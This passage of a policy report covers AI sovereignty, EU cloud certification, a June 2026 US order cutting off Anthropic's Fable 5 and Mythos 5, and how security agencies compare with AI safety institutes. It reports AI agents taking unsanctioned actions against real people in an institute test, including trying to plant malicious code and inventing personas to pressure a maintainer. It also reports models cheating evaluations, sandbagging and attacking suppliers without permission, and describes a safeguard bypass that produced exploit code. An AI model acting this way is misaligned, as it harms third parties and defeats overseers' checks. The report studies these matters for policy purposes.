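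The rules protect data much better than they protect access. S3NS still needs Google's updates, so a US order to stop supplying them could leave it running ageing software. A ministry also cannot get every model through a SecNumCloud-qualified provider. Such a provider can host open-weight models, but Anthropic offers Claude through its own services and three American clouds.

### The dispute over the EU cloud scheme

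France, supported by Italy and Spain, wanted similar rules in the EU cloud certification scheme, EUCS, which the EU agency ENISA began drafting after a Commission request in 2019. Under a 2023 draft, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have reached the highest certification level only through a joint venture in which they held a minority stake. Opponents, including the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and the American companies' trade associations, argued that the rules would reduce customers' choice and had little to do with how well a provider protected its systems.

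A March 2024 draft of the EU's cloud certification scheme (EUCS) replaced the ownership rules with a requirement that providers disclose their foreign ties. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and the French cloud company OVHcloud, asked governments to restore the rules. Two months later, 26 industry groups asked governments not to restore them. The scheme stalled, and *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, by the German think tank cep, considered several options, including adopting EUCS without the sovereignty requirements and revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

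The European Commission took up both ideas in January 2026, when it proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) to replace that act. Certification would rely only on technical criteria and exclude sovereignty requirements as far as possible, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). The Commission said that work on EUCS would then resume, and that the new act and a second law would cover sovereignty and other non-technical risks. It proposed the second law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), in June. *Making CADA Deliver* (2026), a position paper from the cybersecurity industry association Eurosmart, describes CADA's sovereignty framework for cloud services as a complement to EUCS.

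The Dutch side would therefore get the certificate it wanted, and the French side would have to pursue its aims through other laws. But the separation isn't complete, because the Commission's plan would remove "high-risk suppliers" from mobile networks. It would also bar certification bodies from certifying those suppliers' products, so a product could pass every technical test and still be refused a certificate because of its manufacturer.

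SecurityBrief UK's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp targets high risk vendors* (2026) reported that industry figures supported the proposed revision. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), accepted the case for supply-chain rules but warned of "far-reaching measures" and asked for a clearer procedure. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reported that the European Parliament's research service found a strong case for reform but gaps in the supporting analysis. The Parliament's industry committee has the proposal. Tar's *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June* (2026) reported that Cyprus would present a compromise text to the other governments before Ireland took over the negotiations in the summer.

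National agencies continue to write their own rules while the EU scheme is pending. In spring 2026, the BSI published C3A, a separate catalogue for sovereign cloud use, according to CloudComputing-Insider's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The European dispute was mostly about who could read the data. An American order later showed how quickly foreign customers could lose access to the technology.

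On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

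At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Americans abroad could keep their access. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Because it couldn't reliably check nationality, it switched off both models for everybody. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Amazon's cloud business had to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

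Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal provisions cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence, by letter and without public consultation, when an export might serve the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

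Lawyers quickly found weaknesses in the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The department had also long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export if the software stayed on the server. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also cites a pending bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

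In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include attack code written by a model. But this argument supports controlling only the attack code. To justify cutting off foreigners who used the model for ordinary tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet, the government had to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous outputs.

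David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a grave weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was specific enough for the government to check. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls told Congress the decision had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one. The most drastic American intervention in access to an AI model came from an export office, without a formal review that would have brought in the cybersecurity agencies.

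### How access returned, and who was still waiting

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for tests and earlier access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

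SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Fable 5 returned with nationality checks, but Anthropic's announcement mentions none and describes the model as available to users globally. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, so a British bank that had used it to look for flaws had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on foreign partners.

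The lawyer Fiona Phillips told SC Media UK that export rules for semiconductors generally give companies time to adapt their contracts, whereas this order came with little notice. Another expert advised organisations to treat AI models like cloud providers, as outside services that might fail. This means keeping a second model ready and testing whether it can do the work. A second American model may not be enough, because in the same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

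One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond export-control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed the urgent harm and much of the pressure for a quick ruling. Unless a court decides whether the order was legal, the department can claim the same power over the next model.

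### How allied agencies sought access

European agencies had wanted to examine Mythos since April, when Anthropic gave an early version to twelve technology companies and about 40 other organisations. Of eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, and only for discussions, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the US agency CISA also lacked access, although other US agencies were using the model.

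In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Act's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed, the IAPP reported. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to admit ENISA, and CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reported that NATO and South Korea's internet security agency would also join. The export order came after that, in addition to a long negotiation about what ENISA would be allowed to do.

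ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and its access doesn't cover Mythos 5.1.

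The Commission hasn't said whether political pressure or the new legal powers made the difference. The powers are an imperfect tool for this purpose because they are meant to let the Commission, rather than ENISA, check a model's risks. They don't clearly entitle anyone to use the model to search Europe's hospitals and power stations for flaws.

### What the agencies advised

ENISA (2026) published its advice on frontier AI in July, two months before it had access to Mythos 5, and relied on outside research, other agencies and conversations with industry. One company told ENISA that it had gone from about 80 officially numbered software flaws in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools. Checking the reports, writing the fixes and installing them without breaking anything had become harder than finding the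 flaws.

ENISA warned of an "authority gap", in which the committees that approve changes to a company's computers act too slowly to stop an attack that takes minutes. It suggested that providers of critical services may have to let software install some repairs by itself, and admitted that this could cause outages. It also quoted its Dutch counterpart, which called the change structural, and its Irish one, which told organisations to list their equipment and look for components that no longer receive updates. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, cited an estimate that attackers exploit a flaw on average seven days before a repair exists.

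An organisation could follow almost all of this without knowing anything about Mythos, so the lack of access probably did little harm to the general advice. It mattered more for specific questions that nobody can answer by reading about tests on other networks, such as whether Mythos can break into the control systems of a Dutch water company.

ENISA also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. If that is right, both European defenders and criminals will soon have comparable tools, whatever Anthropic or the US government decides.

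The Commission's Action Plan, also from July, promised a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 with criteria for which European organisations should get access to restricted models. The Blueprint is also meant to include plans in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. But the Action Plan has no legal force, as The Record reported, and the Blueprint will put no new obligations on developers. A planned testing platform will let participants use models they can already access, so it will be of little use to organisations without access. The EU's own evaluation capacity, due in 2027, should do more to reduce its dependence on British and American testers.

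### Should an agency judge a supplier's home country?

After the June order it is harder to say that only Chinese and Russian suppliers pose a political risk. The case for considering a supplier's nationality rests on five claims:

1. A supplier can harm its customers by reading their data, altering the product or withdrawing it.
2. The government of its home country can force it to do so.
3. Customers can't reliably prevent this.
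4. Some governments are more likely than others to use such power against the customer's country.
5. A cybersecurity agency is the right body to judge the risk.

Germany's BSI relied on this kind of reasoning in March 2022, when it warned against Kaspersky's antivirus software after Russia invaded Ukraine. It argued that Russia could force the company to attack its customers, or use the company to do so without its knowledge, but it didn't claim to have found anything malicious in the software. German courts let the warning stand. Kaspersky has continued to contest it, and *Kaspersky-Warnung*, by the company's representative Michels, asks for parliamentary scrutiny of how the BSI was carrying out its legal duties. Kaspersky can prove that its present software is clean, but not that the Russian government will never interfere.

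These claims apply much more to some AI models than to others. The table compares a Chinese open-weight model running on an isolated German server with an American model that a German company uses through an American cloud.

| | Chinese model, offline | American model, American cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier read the data? | No | Potentially, since the model works on its servers |
| Can it alter the model? | Only before the download | At any time |
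| Can it withdraw the model? | No | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| Can its government force it to act? | Yes, but only before the download | Yes, though companies can go to court |
| Can the customer prevent harm? | Partly, by limiting what the model may do | Partly, by keeping sensitive data out and a replacement ready |
| Is its government likely to act against Germany? | More likely, as a strategic rival | Less likely, as an ally |

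For the Chinese model, the supplier's nationality matters mainly because someone could have built in a hidden weakness. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so cutting the model off from China would not have prevented the problem. The company didn't conclude that the behaviour was deliberate, and it may have been a side effect of political training. An agency could reasonably allow such a model to sort old documents but not to write software for a power station.

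The agency can point to an actual loss of service with the American model. Germany's good relations with Washington didn't keep Fable 5 running, because the order made no exception for allies. But the American government restored access within three weeks, and a customer could sue it in an open court. A German company might sensibly trust the American supplier more with its secrets, but less with a task that can't stop for three weeks.

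Whether customers can prevent the harm depends on how they use the model, so a single verdict on all of a country's models will often be wrong. The Czech warning about DeepSeek took account of this by exempting isolated open models.

A cybersecurity agency is qualified to judge only part of the risk a supplier poses. Its engineers can determine whether the supplier could read or alter a customer's data, and whether the customer could stop it. They have no special ability to predict how the US or Chinese government will treat Germany in five years. Ministers should make that judgment and answer for it, or companies will end up appealing against a foreign-policy decision as if it were a test result.

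### Security or protectionism?

Critics say sovereignty rules protect domestic industry in the name of security. A 39% limit on foreign ownership removes competitors without making anyone's encryption stronger, and OVHcloud, which sells cloud services, was among the companies that asked for such rules in EUCS. If the best-protected provider is American, excluding it may make customers less safe. European institutions also tend to mix the two aims. For example, ENISA's security advice included a call from its stakeholders to make cybersecurity a strategic use case for European investment in AI.

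Ownership also does not fully predict legal risk. In 2025 a Canadian court upheld a police demand for data that OVHcloud held on servers in France and other countries. The company is French, but it does business in Canada, so a court there could put pressure on it.

Supporters reply that foreign legal compulsion is a technical risk like any other. An administrator who copies a customer's files under a court order uses the same password and exploits the same weakness as one who copies them for a bribe. Security engineers already plan for bribery, so supporters argue that they should plan for legal compulsion too. The same reasoning applies to the June order, since a hospital that loses its AI service has lost availability whether the cause is a flood, a hacker or a letter from the Commerce Department.

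This is a good reply, but if compulsion is a technical risk, customers should be free to deal with it by technical means, which some of the reply's supporters may not like. An American company that stores encrypted files has little to hand over if only the customer in France holds the keys, so an ownership limit adds less protection there. Data sent to a hosted AI model is harder to protect this way because the model normally has to process a letter in plain text to summarise it. Special processors that shield data even from the machine's owner can help, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer, which is usually American.

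The ownership rules are therefore easiest to defend for hosted models that handle secret or very personal material, and hardest for open weights on a customer's own computers. They also can't create a European alternative. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, and that Europeans mostly get them through American platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. France's Mistral is the main exception, and a ministry that wants European ownership, a strong model and control over its own data has few other options.

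## How cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes differ

French experts had to rely partly on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to judge how dangerous Mythos was. Governments created such institutes to make this kind of assessment. Cybersecurity agencies have since started to test models too, and the institutes have moved closer to security work, so their work increasingly overlaps, although their powers are very different.

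### The institutes and their new names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one at NIST the same month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes early tests of models in four areas: hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously.

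On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He announced no staff cuts, and the institute would still study the risk that models could cause harm without a malicious user.

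The institute's later research suggests that the new name narrowed its work less than it might seem. UK AISI's *Blog* lists studies published since the renaming on whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people, why they flatter their users and how much they speed up office work. All of these can happen without an attacker. The institute also helps fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, through a £27 million programme that has chosen its first 60 projects. Bias was not among the four areas of the May 2024 tests, which came before the renaming.

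Some critics were more worried that the institute might take on military work. AI Now (2025), an American research group that often criticises the industry, saw the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess scientific abilities that could serve both civilian and military purposes.

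The American institute changed more. In May 2025 the Trump administration planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February. NIST (2025) said that the centre would stay inside NIST and act as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

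The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests of dangerous abilities after it was renamed, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as the old mission under a new name. But the House Science Committee (2026) lists the evaluation of "adversary" AI systems among the tasks Lutnick assigned to the centre. Before the renaming, it tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart ahead of their release. Many of the evaluations it has published since the renaming are of Chinese models.

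The second American renaming was mostly cosmetic. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) traces the new term to an executive order in September 2026. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present mandate. Its first tasks match, almost word for word, the June 2025 text reproduced by SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows science policy, with "SI" in place of "AI".

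Under that mandate, CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task gives it a reason, which the British institute lacks, to play down risks that foreign regulators might act on.

### The two kinds of body compared

| | AI safety institutes | Cybersecurity agencies |
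|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers set up the British and American bodies inside existing departments | Laws define the work of CISA, the BSI and GCHQ, the NCSC's parent |
| Budget | Britain: about £66 million a year (2025). US: $10 million at the start | CISA: just under $3 billion (fiscal 2024). Britain publishes no separate figure for the NCSC |
| Staff | Britain: more than 30 technical researchers (May 2024) | CISA: about 2,400 people (end of 2025), down from about 3,400 a year earlier |
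| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Voluntary for the NSA under Executive Order 14409. CISA and ENISA had to wait for Mythos |
| Subjects tested | Hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards. Britain also tests deception and persuasion | Networks, software and the security of AI systems. The NSA also tests models' hacking |
| Methods | Set a model tasks, then score the results and read its transcripts | Scan systems, simulate attacks, audit controls, investigate incidents |
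| Publication | Methods and many results | Guidance and warnings. Most findings about particular organisations stay confidential |
| Power to compel | None over developers | CISA and the NSA over parts of government, the BSI and ACN over many companies, the NCSC over almost nobody |
| Independence from government | Part of a ministry | Part of a ministry, a prime minister's office or an intelligence service |
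| Independence from companies | Low for access, since developers can refuse | Higher for network security, but the NSA also needs developers' consent to test models |

EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute* gives the American institute's starting budget. CISA's budget was nearly 300 times as large, but the ratio overstates the difference in what the two could spend on AI, because most of CISA's money goes to protecting government networks and helping organisations that hackers have attacked.

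The British institute can't compel developers to do anything. The AI minister told parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models since 2023, in voluntary collaboration with leading developers (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In November 2026 a committee of MPs warned that voluntary collaboration doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of powers to demand access to models and to stop their deployment.

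British ministers have been reluctant to give the institute such powers. When asked about it in July 2025, Clark replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). On this view, a medical regulator would judge an AI system that reads X-rays, and nobody would license the underlying model. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (DLA Piper, 2026), but it included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would impose stricter duties to report incidents and strengthen enforcement (Policy Connect).

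In October the government said it would explore strengthening that bill against AI systems that evade human control, and would look at how organisations could report near-misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Britain's first legal duties concerning such systems could come from a cybersecurity law. Sector regulators would enforce those duties, while the institute that studies these systems would still depend on invitations.

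CAISI may gain some influence through purchasing. NIST has announced an agreement under which the centre helps GSA evaluate AI models for USAi, a platform for federal employees. If GSA began rejecting models because of the centre's results, developers would lose business by ignoring the centre's tests, and the centre would be closer to being a de facto regulator.

Neither institute is independent of ministers. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the British institute and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute can therefore get its findings to the prime minister quickly, but one of its leaders also helps shape policies that those findings may reflect badly on.

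The institute's relations with companies are close as well. On the day Kyle renamed it, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with the institute, according to UK AISI. A harsh report could in principle lead a company to end the institute's access, stop investing in Britain, or both. So far the institute has still published unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

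### Testing a model and testing a network

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two experiments.

The first used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model had to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, and it earned credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

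In the second experiment, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack once, whereas the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

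The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. But a real company might be harder to attack, because the practice network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it.

An American centre with orders to assess "adversary" systems has an obvious interest in finding that a Chinese model lags behind. But the British institute co-signed the result, and the 41 flaws come from a public benchmark that other researchers can run. The institutes published on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes had no power to delay the release, though they could warn the public about the model.

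In a 2023 security assessment, by contrast, a CISA team posed as a hostile state's hackers and attacked a federal agency without warning its security staff. The team got into one part of the network through a web server the agency hadn't updated, and into another by sending employees phishing emails. It then found administrators' passwords stored without protection, took control of the agency's Windows computers and moved on into a partner organisation. The agency's defenders noticed nothing for about five months. CISA published the lessons in 2024 without naming the agency.

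CISA's team found weaknesses that no test of a model could reveal, such as an unprotected password in a particular place, and the agency it tested could fix them. The team also tested the agency's staff, who had failed to notice the intruders. But its results applied only to that agency. The Kimi K3 results apply to every poorly defended network that someone with the model might attack, though a hospital can't use them to determine whether its own network is one of these.

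An accident at the British institute shows why investigators may need both methods. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing seven models in 122 runs on two practice networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

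In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents had not escaped. The institute found no resulting harm.

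An ordinary network alarm caught the activity three days after it began, and reading the agents' transcripts helped explain it. The agents were trying to solve the exercise, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look unsolvable unless they went outside it. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, since in some runs an agent did the same thing even when it had what it needed. An investigator with only the software project's records would probably have mistaken the agent for a human fraudster.

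The incident also exposed two mistakes by the institute that would have been less excusable at a cybersecurity agency. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

### Where the two converge

The British institute draws on the NCSC's expertise and works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that also includes the NCSC and GCHQ. The NCSC and the institute have published together on how methods for reporting software flaws could help with flaws in AI safeguards, and on how defenders can use advanced models. People also move between these organisations. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director in late 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

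Since October 2026 the NCSC and AISI have also been working out how Britain should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. The announcement of this work reported that two government pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The pilots used frontier models, which AI safety institutes study, to look for weaknesses, a long-standing task of cybersecurity agencies.

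In the United States, the NSA worked on the October guidance with CAISSI and CISA through its own Super Intelligence Security Center, according to NSA (2026). An AI developer there can now deal with two government centres with "super intelligence" in their names, one in a standards institute and the other in an intelligence service.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has gone furthest in building on cybersecurity methods. It belongs to a government technology agency that also handles information security. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) starts from NIST's standard procedure for cyber incidents, in which an organisation prepares for incidents, detects and analyses them, contains them, recovers and learns from them. The institute keeps this procedure but argues that it doesn't fully cover systems whose behaviour can change while they run and whose reasoning is hidden from staff.

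It therefore proposes to judge an organisation on two further abilities. Observability is how well staff can follow what an AI system is doing and why, and controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage. Suppose a shop's ordering agent suddenly buys ten times too much milk. If staff can switch the agent off but can't see why it placed the order, they will probably stop all its purchases, including bread. If they can see that a faulty sales figure caused the order but can't intervene, they can't prevent the excess milk from arriving. With both abilities, they can block milk orders while they correct the figure.

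The Japanese institute defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways, beyond what society or the organisation will tolerate. This is much broader than the American definition of a control incident, and could include a recruitment system that unexpectedly starts rejecting older applicants. The institute adds that many AI incidents will first look like cyber incidents and be traced to the AI system only after later analysis. A company's security team will therefore probably deal with them first, whichever government body is nominally in charge.

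In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives security agencies the stronger role. It requires officials to consult NIST when developing the hacking benchmark and the framework for developers, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST when deciding which models are covered. CAISSI still leads the government's unclassified evaluations, so it may test a model thoroughly and publish the result without having any formal say in whether that model is covered.

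### Who should lead?

Those who want cybersecurity agencies in charge can point to the work that follows a test. If a new model can shut down water pumps, somebody has to warn the water companies that night, compare the method with secret intelligence about foreign hackers, and get government departments to repair their systems. CISA does this kind of work all the time and can back it with binding directives. An AI safety institute can report the danger to CISA but would rely on CISA to act. The British institute's accident strengthens the argument, since handling a powerful hacking model safely is also an operational skill.

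The case for putting CISA or the NCSC in charge is weaker on authority than on skill, because neither agency can make a developer hand over a model. Putting either in charge would only change which body has to ask developers to cooperate voluntarily.

Supporters of the institutes reply that even a test of hacking can go wrong if the testers don't understand how models behave. In July 2026 the British institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. A model that finds the answer instead of breaking into the practice network gets a high score that is a poor measure of its skill. According to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute said that no model had yet cheated its way past the manual review behind its published results, but warned that such reviews may not keep up. Models can also deliberately do badly, which is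 called sandbagging. A sandbagging model could stay below the NSA's threshold while being just as dangerous as one above it. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

Some of the largest risks also have little to do with hacking, so a cybersecurity agency could fully protect an advanced AI system from theft and still not know whether the system itself was safe. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the institute (reproduced in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that nobody knows how far this will go. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that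 they will work on more powerful systems.

The campaign group ControlAI would go further and make the institute a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. This would end its dependence on developers' goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard as a serious weakness now that its access to unreleased models has come under threat. But developers might share less with researchers who could later fine them, and the researchers would spend more time preparing for court. Parliament could avoid some of these problems by giving the institute a right of access and another body the power to stop a release. The MPs' committee already lists the lack of each as a separate gap.

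The third position is that neither kind of body should lead the other, because each can catch the other's mistakes. Competent testers can easily reach different answers about the same model. Britain's AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear. If the NSA stopped its tests early and judged a model harmless, a second team using more computing power might find the error before the model reached the public. A second opinion is especially valuable when the first comes from an agency that may also want to use the model for spying. The institutes need checking too, and AISI plans to have METR, the nonprofit evaluator, review its July accident.

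Having two separate bodies means that developers have to support two sets of tests, more people handle a model that could do great damage if it leaked, and both bodies compete for the same few specialists. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposed outside assessors for the NSA's tests. She accepts that another layer takes time and money but thinks this is manageable.

Keeping the cybersecurity agency and the AI safety institute separate is worth these drawbacks when judging models, because there is usually time for a second opinion and a mistake may be impossible to undo. Separation makes less sense in an emergency, when a dispute over who is in charge would help the attacker. During one, the cybersecurity agency should lead, with the institute's researchers on call to explain what the model is doing.

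CAISI can't correct the NSA's mistakes in evaluating models if it never sees the classified benchmark or the scores. The president could change this without a new law by amending the order to require the NSA's director to consult NIST on each designation and give cleared CAISI staff the test results.

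## What the security framing leaves out

Even if the NSA and CAISI shared every test result, the results would mostly cover dangerous abilities and weak protection. An AI system can do well on both and still wrongly deprive someone of a job. Under the security framing, AI risk is mainly a matter of attackers, vulnerabilities and protected systems. Critics of this framing worry that other harms get too little attention when cybersecurity agencies set the standards.

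### The argument, premise by premise

The worry is easier to test as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Security practice looks for threats to systems.
2. Some serious AI harms involve no attacker and no breach.
3. Where organisations judge AI by security standards, attention and money follow those standards.
4. Organisations therefore neglect the harms that involve no attacker and no breach.

Security teams mostly look for threats to systems, although the law is broader. The US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, also covers violations of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". Read literally, this would include the illegal rejection of a job applicant. Security teams don't read it that way, because their tools and training are for finding intruders. But the agencies' recent work on AI agents that misbehave without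 an attacker suggests that this habit can change.

Harms without an attacker or a breach are easy to find. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which would mean the software worked as the company intended.

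The evidence that attention and money follow security standards is weaker. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work when it became the AI Security Institute. In the United States, President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Both changes fit the premise, but both came from politicians changing their priorities, and neither shows that a security standard caused the shift.

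Cyber incidents can also draw attention to other risks. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported in September that the summer's incidents had made lawmakers in both parties worry about developers losing control of their models. A bipartisan Senate bill owed more to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety concerns, than to the incidents. Attention does not always produce new rules. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, reported that members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee suggested at a hearing on 2 December that existing law might already provide suitable means of enforcement.

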